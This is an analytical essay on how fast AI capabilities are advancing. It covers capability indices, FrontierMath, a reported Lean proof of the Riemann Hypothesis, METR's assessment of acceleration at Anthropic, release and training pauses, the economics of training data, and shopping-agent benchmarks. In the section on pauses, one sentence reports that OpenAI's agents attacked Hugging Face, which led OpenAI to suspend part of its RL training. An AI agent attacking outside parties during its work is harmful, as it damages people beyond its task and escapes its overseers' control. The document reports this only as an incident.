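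The index's zero point is arbitrary, but a 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts. If that factor is 2.7, a model at 50% rises to 73% and a model at 90% rises to 96%. A steady rise in the index is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. In METR's formula, the 50% horizon t satisfies log t = a/b, so if a rises by the same amount each year and b stays fixed, t grows by the same factor each year.

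Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of around 8 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a pace of about 16 points a year. By this measure, progress in public models sped up once, in 2024, and has been fairly steady since. Even Claude Mythos, whose result on METR's chart caused so much alarm, was not far off the trend in a graph by Naam that Marcus cites.

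The index can only include abilities for which someone has built a benchmark, and most benchmarks consist of questions and tasks with checkable answers. Companies also train their models on similar material. If that training helps more with tests than with other work, the index will rise faster than general ability.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath, another Epoch AI project, is a set of math problems that take experts hours or days to solve and have answers a program can check. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score rose from about 10% to about 25% during 2025, and that this and similar gains came largely without bigger training runs. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the 43 problems in the corrected version of the hardest tier, and Epoch AI declared that tier saturated.

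FrontierMath scores should be interpreted with care. The June 2026 correction addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so some answers previously marked wrong may have been right. Epoch AI has also disclosed that OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to most of the original problems. The grader checks only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a good guess. These issues alone cannot plausibly explain a rise from a few per cent to nearly 98%, but they make the exact rate of improvement hard to determine.

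New theorems are better evidence in one respect, because no answer exists for a model to have seen. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero of the zeta function (an input at which the function equals zero) has a real part of exactly one half. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed.

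The proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, and rejects the file if any step fails. This is much stricter than ordinary refereeing. The original version had 17.4 million lines, far too many for anyone to read. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, which a determined team of specialists could read.

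After a successful Lean check, people still have to confirm that the statement at the end of the file is the Riemann Hypothesis, that the proof relies on no additional assumptions, and that the file passes on a computer outside the company that produced it. These checks are far easier than understanding the argument, since the statement takes only a few lines and Lean's main mathematical library already contains a version of it. Anthropic has an interest in the result, so confirmation by outside mathematicians matters. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance among mathematicians.

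If the proof stands, it is very hard to reconcile with the claim that the best models stopped improving in 2024 or 2025. It is weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because it is only one theorem and Alpoge shares the credit, so it is unclear how much the mathematician contributed. thezvi describes a continuing stream of other proofs, including some from Google, and an astonished reaction from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. But mathematics is unusually well suited to automatic checking, so success there does not imply similar progress in other fields.

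### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Most of this evidence concerns publicly available models. The best outside evidence on unreleased models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to the passages thezvi quotes, they saw benchmark scores for internal models and records of pretraining, RL, computing power, headcount and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

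METR estimated that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Its main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

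The interval does not capture every source of error. If METR or Anthropic chose October 2025 as the dividing line because the curve seemed to bend there, the ratio is probably somewhat too high, since people who look for a bend tend to find one. The one-year period also contains few models. METR lists reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration: the AECI concentrates on verifiable tasks, Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and factors other than AI may have contributed more than METR allowed. But some growth rates had risen again recently, and the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' practical effects, both of which would make the estimate too low.

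Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress. If the pace has doubled, for example, Anthropic would be advancing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI assistance. METR was told that the help came mainly from assistance to human researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

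Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a similar survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

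The two figures may still be consistent. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. Training runs still take weeks, limited computing power still delays experiments, and people still have to decide what to try.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano instead attribute much of the acceleration to rising inputs. The pace of progress can be treated as a weighted sum of the growth rates of a company's inputs, such as training compute, researchers, computing power for experiments, and data. Steady growth in these inputs then produces steady progress. For progress to speed up, at least one input has to grow faster than before, or the company has to get more out of the inputs it has.

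METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that METR thinks these could not explain why it lasted. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The rising-inputs explanation therefore fits the start of the acceleration better than its continuation.

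The explanations also overlap, because the computing power that runs AI agents is an input too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at the prices outside customers pay, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Usage had risen 62% in a month, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. If Anthropic's spending is similar, its acceleration could be due to both AI and much higher spending.

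Whether the acceleration lasts depends on how much of it came from higher spending and how much from better agents at a given cost. Growth of 62% a month would multiply spending more than 300 times in a year, which no company could sustain, so an acceleration that depended on such growth would fade. An acceleration that came mostly from better agents could continue, and each new model might add to it. METR's public evidence is not enough to separate the two, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative, including, by Rodriguez's account, most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

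Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal, and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outsider who read the full report of about 100 pages might therefore be unsure too. Infobae notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that a rapid pace is attractive to investors, which is another reason for some caution.

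There are still reasons to take the conclusion seriously. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The finding was also somewhat inconvenient for Anthropic, which has promised stricter security and monitoring by the time AI doubles the pace of its research. In August the company had said its models had not reached that point, but Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report as evidence that they probably had. A doubling in one company's progress on verifiable tasks seems more likely than not, but how much of it is due to AI is much less certain.

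### Unreleased models and pauses

METR's estimate depends on models the public has never used. The Indian Express lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration rose from 1.7 times, in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9 times with the newer internal models. thezvi thinks it is defensible to conclude from the public models alone that the rate jumped at Mythos and otherwise did not change.

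When progress is steady, a fixed delay between training and release doesn't distort its apparent pace, but a changing delay does. If every model came out six months late, the public curve would be six months behind but equally steep. Suppose instead that capability inside a company at time t is C(t), and the public gets models after a delay L(t) that can change. Public capability is then C(t − L(t)), which rises at the internal rate multiplied by (1 − L′), where L′ is the rate at which the delay grows. If the delay lengthens by one month every four months, public progress is 25% slower than internal progress.

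During a pause in releases, the delay between internal and public progress grows by a month every month, and public progress stops however fast the lab is advancing internally. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in autumn 2026. It released GPT-6 Astra in September and then, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. By Thanksgiving, as thezvi notes, it had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. A chart of its flagship models would show a flat stretch and then a jump, but neither would be much evidence of how fast OpenAI's research was moving.

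A pause in training is different because it also slows progress inside the company. OpenAI said in August that it had suspended part of its RL training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. If pauses like this became longer and more common, measured progress would slow, and sceptics could mistake a deliberate slowdown for a technical limit. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

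Internal results can mislead in the other direction, because a company can run an unreleased model with far more computing power than a customer would buy. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, suggests a difference of about 10,000 times. Such a model is relevant to how fast the company's own research might go, but it is weak evidence of what the public will soon be able to use.

Independent tests often lag behind even public releases. In July 2026 METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", which estimates the point at which AI agents become more expensive than people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the paper did not cover Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which all came out after the models it tested. Anthropic claimed that Opus 5 wasted less effort on dead ends and needed 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance. The new measure was meant to detect this kind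 of improvement.

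## The case that progress depends on where training data is cheap

A third view is that the best models keep improving, but fastest where training data is cheap. Their abilities rise quickly on tasks that a model can practise at low cost and a program can grade, and lag elsewhere. If this is right, the charts in the previous section are accurate for the tasks they include but a poor guide to other work, because nearly all the charted tasks are easy to grade.

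The first reasoning models fit this pattern. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that OpenAI's o1 gained most in fields with verifiable rewards, and that reasoning models struggled to improve where success was harder to define.

But a gap between fields does not prove that the cost of data caused it. Companies also work hardest on what customers will pay for, and a founder told Barber and Denain that AI laboratories look for tasks that are both valuable and quantifiable. Coding is both, so some of its lead over shopping may reflect the laboratories' greater effort. The data explanation is more convincing if training a model to shop would be hard even for a company determined to do it.

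### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) separates shortages of data into quantity, quality and coverage, a distinction it credits to Herbie Bradley. In a quantity shortage, a developer has the right kind of example but needs more, such as extra coding tasks at the same level of difficulty. In a quality shortage, the examples show the right skill at too low a standard. In a coverage shortage, the skill is missing from the data. For instance, a collection of finished financial spreadsheets does not show the steps an analyst took to build them.

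The remedies differ too. A program can often generate more of the kind of data a developer already has, while better examples usually require filtering or paid experts. To fix a coverage shortage, someone has to record something that nobody has recorded before.

Even coding has some of these problems. Bug fixes with tests are plentiful, but a test shows only that the code works. A researcher told Barber and Denain that some passing solutions are much better designed than others. There is also little data on research taste, such as how a good scientist decides which experiment to run.

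Shopping has a more basic coverage problem. The web is full of product pages and reviews, but they seldom show what a particular buyer wanted, which alternatives the buyer rejected and why, or whether the purchase turned out well. Retailers' records of clicks, orders and returns contain some of this information, but they are private and don't show what the buyer was thinking before visiting the site.

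### Buying shoes and fixing bugs

Coding data is cheap because programmers produce it in their normal work. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, automatically turns this work into tasks. It starts with about 450,000 proposed changes to 30,000 software projects on GitHub and selects those that solved a described problem, were accepted by the project and came with tests. A language model then works out how to install each project, and a program runs the tests with and without the programmer's fix. SWE-rebench keeps a task only if at least one test fails without the fix, every such test passes with it, and nothing else breaks.

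This leaves only 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the original changes, but nobody has to write a grader because the original programmers already wrote the tests for their own use. Another system, SWE-smith, creates tasks by inserting bugs into working code and checking that a test fails. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub.

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy running shoes for under $120, with delivery by Friday. A program can check the price, the size and the delivery date, but not whether the shoes are a good choice. That depends on preferences the buyer never mentioned, such as a dislike of bright colours or a willingness to pay $135 for a pair that lasts. The agent could ask, but answering twenty questions might be as much work for the buyer as doing the shopping, so the agent also has to learn which questions are worth asking.

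Feedback on a shoe purchase is slow and ambiguous. A bug fix can be scored within minutes, but a buyer may return shoes after three weeks because they pinch, because a cheaper pair turned up, or because the buyer has given up running. A buyer who keeps them may like them or may just not want the hassle of returning them. If each round of training had to wait 30 days for returns, a company could complete only about 12 rounds a year, however much it spent.

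Real shopping also doesn't suit the group-based RL method described earlier, which compares several attempts at the same task. A program can restore a software project to the same state before each attempt, but a real shop's prices, stock and page layouts change between attempts. Buyers also don't want to purchase several versions of an item just to train an agent.

Some shops block AI agents. Amazon has barred most of them from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool, according to Barber and Denain. Kourabi and Patel point out that agents would let customers bypass the site's advertisements. They reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was negotiating with Amazon for access, and OpenAI had already arranged a checkout service with Shopify and Etsy. This obstacle is commercial rather than technical, so a contract could remove it quickly.

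### What a copied shop leaves out

A copied website avoids several of these problems. An agent can attempt the same purchase many times without spending money and get a score immediately. Kourabi and Patel report that specialist firms hire programmers to build imitations of sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, and that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of sites to train its ChatGPT Agent.

A useful copy has to behave like the original as well as look like it. Search results must be plausible, filters must work, stock and delivery dates must agree from page to page, and the site must record the final order for the grader. A laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many builders use AI to hastily make buggy websites that are useless for training. Bugs can also teach an agent bad habits. For example, if the filter for wide shoes never works in the copy, the agent will learn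 to ignore it on the real site.

Preferences are harder to copy. A designer can write a profile of an imaginary customer, hide it from the agent, and have a second language model answer the agent's questions as that customer. A grader then compares the agent's purchase with the profile. This makes preferences checkable, but only those that somebody thought to write down. It also leaves out the reaction of a real customer, who might find when the product arrives that the colour looked better on the screen.

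The copy will likewise contain fake reviews, misleading discounts and unwanted insurance in the basket only if the designer adds them. Each trick is easy to add once someone has noticed it, but sellers keep inventing new ones.

### The price of rare success

Even a perfect copy would be expensive to learn from if the agent rarely succeeded, because a group of attempts that all get the same score teaches the model nothing. When each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that a group of n contains both successes and failures is

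P(mix) = 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

With a success rate of 2%, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − 0.02^8 − 0.98^8, or about 15%. With a success rate of 50%, it is about 99%.

Converting these chances into costs requires a price per attempt. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes $7.50, based on 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. Mechanize sells RL environments, so it has an interest in making compute look expensive by comparison, but the ratios below would be the same at any price.

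| Success rate | Groups of eight with a mix | Compute per mixed group | Compute per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | $402 | $375 |
| 10% | 57% | $105 | $75 |
| 50% | 99% | $60 | $15 |

At a 2% success rate, the company pays for about 54 attempts to get one useful group, and that group usually contains a single success. Larger groups don't solve the problem. With 64 attempts per group, 73% of groups contain both successes and failures, but each group costs $480, and the company still needs an average of 50 attempts per success.

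Rare success also makes grading errors more harmful. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 2% of bad purchases. If the agent succeeds half the time, about 2% of the purchases the grader passes are bad. If the agent succeeds 2% of the time, about half are bad, so training reinforces bad purchases almost as often as good ones. Training is therefore much harder in a field with both rare success and unreliable grading than in one with either problem alone.

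Developers can reduce this problem with a grader that gives partial credit, say for the right size or delivery date, which can distinguish between attempts that all fail overall. The model can also imitate successful examples before it starts RL, which raises its initial success rate. An interviewee told Barber and Denain that imitation is the more practical method where good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. Builders also mix tasks of different difficulty, so that the model can start to solve some of the harder ones as it improves. By the figures in the table, raising the success rate from 2% to 10% cuts the compute per success by 80%, so each success takes the most compute early in training.

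### What laboratories pay

Most contracts for training data are private, so the public figures are estimates from people in the trade.

| Item | Estimated price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | one interviewee of Barber and Denain |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | several interviewees of Barber and Denain |
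| Compute to train on one task, over five uses | $2,400 | Mechanize |

Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. A single copied website can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads its cost across them.

Reliable prices for expert demonstrations are harder to find. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. If a banker charged $100 an hour and took ten hours, one example would cost $1,000, not counting the cost of checking it. Kourabi and Patel put the annual revenue of Surge, one of the main firms supplying such experts, at close to $1 billion.

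In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. The amount it went on to spend is not public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion worth of compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, spending $1 billion a year on environments would be about a twelfth of the cost of this compute.

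If shopping tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, a laboratory could buy as many as DeepSeek used for coding for between $5 million and $50 million. A large laboratory could probably afford that, so price is unlikely to be the reason shopping lags. Barber and Denain heard that the main difficulty is keeping quality high as production grows. Finding experts is fairly easy, but someone has to manage them, check their work and make sure that they aren't getting a language model to do it. The claim that progress depends on cheap data is therefore stronger if "cheap" also means quick to produce, easy to check and endlessly repeatable. Coding data has these qualities, and money cannot fully supply them where they are missing.

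### Learning on the job and costly mistakes

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 exchange with Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he argues that agents can learn to handle unusual cases, but that much of this learning has to happen inside real organisations doing real work. Developers must therefore wait for the cases to arise, and they need customers who will tolerate the failures in the meantime.

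Narayanan treats the damage done by errors as a separate problem from scarce data. He found OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports, more useful than a web agent for shopping, because a poor report does less damage than a bad purchase. Suppose a good result saves the user $10 worth of time. If a bad report takes $2 worth of time to discard, the tool is worth using if it succeeds more than 2/(10 + 2), or 17%, of the time. If a bad purchase costs $40 to put right, the agent has to succeed more than 80% of the time. An agent that succeeded 60% of the time at both tasks would be worth using only for reports.

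A shop could lower that threshold by asking the buyer to approve each order, although checking the order uses up some of the time saved. Costly errors also make real-world data scarcer. At a 2% success rate, an agent makes 49 bad purchases for every good one. At $40 each, the bad purchases come to $1,960, several times the cost of the compute.

Cotra replied that practice in games, code and simulations might carry over to messier work. A model that had made ten million attempts at video games might need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's work instead of ten million. She also suspected that AI systems were unreliable because they lacked one or two abilities, chiefly noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples. A system that acquired these abilities might become reliable in many fields at once.

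They agreed on much of what would settle the matter. Narayanan said that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view, as would a capability such as wedding planning developed almost entirely in a laboratory. He would also find an agent that shopped reliably "super convincing", even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he expected costs to fall. But he had seen no sign that extra compute alone would make agents reliable. Both transfer and reliability can be measured.

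### Paying to teach each skill

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) notes that laboratories buy environments in which models practise using web browsers and spreadsheets, whereas people learn new software as they need it. He argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AI with the general abilities of a person is not close.

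Patel illustrates this with a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel agrees but thinks this misses the point, because her laboratory prepares slides in its own way and her next small task will be different. Teaching a model one such skill would cost $250,000 if it took 500 training tasks at $500 each, while a new colleague might learn it in an afternoon.

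The dilemma is less strict than it looks. A company might sensibly buy training environments to sell a better product this year, even if it expected models to learn on the job in three years. It may also be more efficient to train a model once to use a browser than to have each copy learn separately. Patel accepts this for common tools, but says most jobs require knowledge specific to one company or laboratory, which this kind of training does not help with.

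Patel put a version of the argument to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said that Anthropic did not build environments to teach every skill, and compared them to the text used in pretraining. Early language models trained on a narrow range of writing and generalised poorly, and GPT-2 did better because it learned from a broad sample of the web. He expects broader RL to have the same effect, though he admitted a little doubt about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Amodei has a commercial interest in this forecast, but his account explains why a company might buy many environments without believing that it needs one for every job.

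Another reply, from a reader of Patel's essay, is that even if AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person, 10,000 copies working at once could gather it in a tenth of the time a person would take. The reader conceded that this fails for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Personal shopping is in between. Thousands of agents could learn together how shops work and what buyers usually want, but they could not learn one buyer's taste by serving other people.

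### Abilities that leave little trace

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) attributes the uneven abilities of AI models to gaps in their training data. Models learn mostly from the products of human thought, such as text and images, which leave out most of the thinking behind them. A finished spreadsheet, for example, doesn't show the steps the analyst took to make it. The paper uses "dark matter" to mean abilities that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, including monitoring one's own work, changing a failing strategy, learning throughout life and understanding other people.

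In one test, three leading models from late 2025 each tried ten times to build a web app with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models could write sophisticated code for a board with movable pieces, but most failures came from impossible chess positions. In separate sessions, Claude Code kept repeating its failing approach after feedback, although it had already loaded software that could have checked the positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the board but would probably have tried out the puzzles.

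Mineault and colleagues also fitted curves to show how success rates fall as tasks get longer. On a task ten times as long as their 50% horizon, models succeed about 4% of the time and people about 20%. The shape of the models' curves changed little between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos, even though horizons grew 240-fold. Mineault and colleagues take the gap between models and people as a sign that models are worse at recovering from mistakes. But the human curve pools people of different skill, and experts finish long tasks that others fail. That would flatten the curve even if nobody recovered from mistakes.

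Benchmarks may miss such weaknesses. Mineault and colleagues sorted the 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported for three models and found that very few tested the missing abilities. One that did was ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles whose rules the solver has to discover. The exact count is uncertain because a language model did the sorting.

The best score on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, has since risen from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September on the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. This counts against the idea that models cannot acquire such flexibility without data from human minds. It is still consistent with the broader claim that progress follows measurement, since the improvement came after someone had built a test. But that claim is hard to refute if a weak field counts as unmeasured and an improving one as newly measured.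 Testing it fairly would require predicting in advance which fields will improve.

As a remedy, Mineault and colleagues propose training models on records of human thought, including eye movements, spoken reasoning and brain activity. They suggest about 500 hours of good recordings as a first milestone. It is unknown whether this would work, and they acknowledge that ordinary AI research may smooth out the unevenness first.

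### Expensive data as a delay

The main reply to all these arguments is that expensive data slows a field without stopping it. In an ambitious version of this case, Forethought expects AI to automate AI research first, and then to invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. After that, 1,000 people in each occupation could supply more than 300 years of experience by recording their work for four months. Firms might refuse to share such records with a company that also serves their competitors, but Forethought thinks exclusive contracts could overcome this.

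Forethought argues that a new learning method developed in a data centre should still work elsewhere. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the same learning method, AlphaZero, mastered both games. This is a good reason to expect a new method to be widely useful if someone finds it, though not evidence that anyone will find it soon. Forethought accepts that poor data could significantly delay the automation of AI research itself.

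A more modest version requires no such invention. Suppose a field needs k times as much spending on data as coding does to reach the same level, and spending in both fields starts at the same amount and grows by a factor of g each year. The field then trails coding by log k / log g years. If it needs ten times as much and spending triples every year, the delay is about two years.

METR's comparison of fields suggests delays of that order. The 40- to 100-fold gap in time horizons between software and operating a computer by sight is five to seven doublings, or roughly two to four years if horizons double every four to seven months. METR did not show that the cost of data caused the gap, but horizons in the two fields grew at similar rates, as one would expect from a delay.

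The formula assumes money can buy the missing data. More spending will produce better copies of shops, more tasks and more careful graders, but it will not make a customer decide sooner whether to keep a pair of shoes, and it will not get agents into a site whose owner refuses to admit them.

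## Shopping and web tasks as a test of the data argument

If a shortage of data holds shopping agents back, general-purpose models should improve slowly at shopping, and a model trained on good shopping data should improve quickly. The second prediction is easier to test, because a researcher can train one model on shopping and compare it with others. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ShopSimulator* at Alibaba, which owns the Chinese shopping site Taobao.

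### A simulated shop

ShopSimulator is a reinforcement learning environment with 1.3 million Taobao products in 12 domains. The experiments used a curated subset of just over 20,000 products because the full catalogue was slow and expensive to run. The subset is still hard because its smallest categories each contain about 120 similar items.

For each task, an annotator picked a product and wrote a request that only this product satisfied, without copying words from its title. In the simplest version, the agent receives the whole request at once. In the conversational version, a second language model plays a customer who starts with a vague wish and gives details only when the agent asks. Each version comes with or without a profile of the customer's sizes, favourite brands and recent searches, which makes four scenarios. When there is a profile, some requirements appear only there.

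The grader checks the category, the attributes (such as shock absorption in a shoe), the options (such as size and colour) and the price. It can combine them in two ways:

loose score = c · (attributes matched + options matched + m) / (attributes wanted + options wanted + 1)

strict score = c · (share of attributes matched) · (share of options matched) · m

Here c measures how closely the product's category matches the request, and m is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a customer wants four attributes and two options, and the agent buys a product that has all six but costs too much. The loose score is 6/7, or 0.86, and the strict score is zero. A purchase counts as a full success only if everything matches.

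GPT-5 did best of the 14 models, with an average full-success rate of 32.65%. Its average loose score, which gives partial credit for the same purchases, was 59%. GPT-5 succeeded 41% of the time with a complete request and no profile, but only 24% of the time in conversations with a profile. Most models did worse in conversation, but Claude 4 Sonnet did better, at 38% compared with 30% with a complete request.

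Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the errors in Claude 4 Sonnet's failed attempts. In 46% of the cases where the agent pressed the buy button, it had not confirmed the details with the customer, and in 31% the customer had already rejected the product. When there was a profile, the agent overlooked relevant preferences in 56% of failed attempts and read too much into them in 36%. Many of these mistakes have little to do with taste. A program can easily detect that an agent bought shoes after the customer rejected them, so training should be able to correct this.

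The success rates may slightly understate how well the agents did, because a real customer might be happy with a product other than the one the annotator had in mind. When expert annotators replaced the simulated customer in 20 conversations, the success rates of four models stayed the same or changed by about three points. That suggests the simulated customer behaves enough like a person for this purpose, but it doesn't show that the target was the only good purchase.

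### What training added

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitated 6,000 successful attempts by GPT-4.1. In RL, it practised in the simulated shop with GRPO, the group-based method described earlier. These are the full-success rates, with the strict score as the reward in RL:

| Scenario | GPT-5, untrained on the shop | Qwen3-8B before | After imitation | After RL | After both |
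|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 41% | 14% | 32% | 30% | 39% |
| Complete request, profile | 36% | 17% | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| Conversation | 29% | 6% | 29% | 22% | 36% |
| Conversation, profile | 24% | 14% | 30% | 28% | 34% |

After both kinds of training, the small model beat GPT-5 in three scenarios and came within two points in the fourth. With imitation alone, it beat GPT-4.1, the model it imitated, in all four, probably because it was trained only on GPT-4.1's successes.

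Imitation taught the model the routine of searching, comparing and buying, but also made it more likely to ignore the customer's profile. It did so in 42% of attempts with a complete request, up from 28%. RL alone reduced this to 18%, and combining the two methods reduced it to 8%. The strict reward usually worked better than the loose one, which gives a high score to a purchase with one serious fault.

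This is the best evidence in this field for the data explanation, because it comes from an experiment with known training data. A few thousand demonstrations and some practice made up for most or all of the gap in general ability between Qwen3-8B and GPT-5. However, the comparison favours Qwen3-8B, which trained with the same catalogue, style of request and simulated customer as in the test, while GPT-5 had seen none of them before. In 20 conversations with human annotators as customers, Qwen3-8B's success rate was 15% before training, 40% after imitation and 35% after RL, so it had not merely learned the simulated customer's quirks, though it may have learned the shop's.

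Training also left the success rate in conversation at about 35%. More data might raise that figure, or a more capable model might be needed, but we can't tell which from an experiment with one small model.

### Newer models on the same test

Comparing scores across different shopping benchmarks is a poor way to measure progress. GPT-5 scored 33% on ShopSimulator, 40% on a test from the online marketplace Shopee and below 70% on a test that another Alibaba team describes in *Shopping Companion* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The model is the same, so the differences come from the tests. Measuring progress requires running older and newer models on the same test.

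*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026), the Shopee test, evaluated seven models on 662 tasks with real Amazon products. Some of the customer's requirements are in the request, some are in a profile the agent has to open, and the agent can learn others only by asking the right question. GPT-5 got 39.6% of the tasks right, its successor GPT-5.4 got 47.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 57.1%.

The breakdown by type of requirement matters more for the data argument. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the share of requirements met rose from 86% to 88% for those in the request, from 59% to 70% for those in the profile, and from 65% to 71% for those the agent had to ask about. The gains were largest for hidden preferences, where the data shortage should be worst. This contradicts the simple claim that a field without cheap data stands still. It is still consistent with the claim that progress follows spending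 on data, because OpenAI has been buying copied websites and may have trained GPT-5.4 on similar tasks.

Hidden requirements were still harder than stated ones for every model. Average accuracy was 27% when a request left three or more requirements unstated, and 52% when it left at most one. Adding stated requirements had no such effect. Nearly all the models opened the profile, but they often failed to act on what it contained. GPT-5.4 questioned the customer in every task and Claude Opus 4.6 in at most a fifth of them, yet they met similar shares of the hidden requirements.

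*ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a test from the retailer JD.com, gives a less encouraging comparison. In it, 11 models had to assemble baskets of products that work together, such as the parts of a computer, within a budget and using the best combination of coupons. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 49.5% of the tasks, about the same as the older Claude Opus 4.6 (49.8%). GPT-5.5 did best with 61.2%, but it also wrote the tasks, which may have given it an advantage.

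To succeed, an agent has to pass four checks: the choice of products, the rules on budgets and coupons, the quality of the answer and the accuracy of its figures. GPT-5.5 passed them 84%, 84%, 92% and 90% of the time, respectively. If the checks were independent, it would pass all four 59% of the time, close to the actual 61%. Its failures therefore seem to be spread across the checks, and fixing one weakness would not make it reliable.

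The models were also tested with and without time to reason before answering.

With reasoning, the share of tasks in which the models found the best coupons rose by 17 percentage points on average, while the share in which they chose suitable products rose by 7. Choosing coupons is a small optimisation problem with a checkable answer, so even within one shopping task, reasoning helps more with the part that is easy to grade.

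*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) tested eight open models, which anyone can download, in 100 trials each. The models filled the cart exactly right in 30% to 57% of trials. Qwen3-30B, the weakest, tended to stop before buying everything. Qwen3.5-35B found more of the wanted items than any other model but also bought unwanted ones.

### Web and computer use

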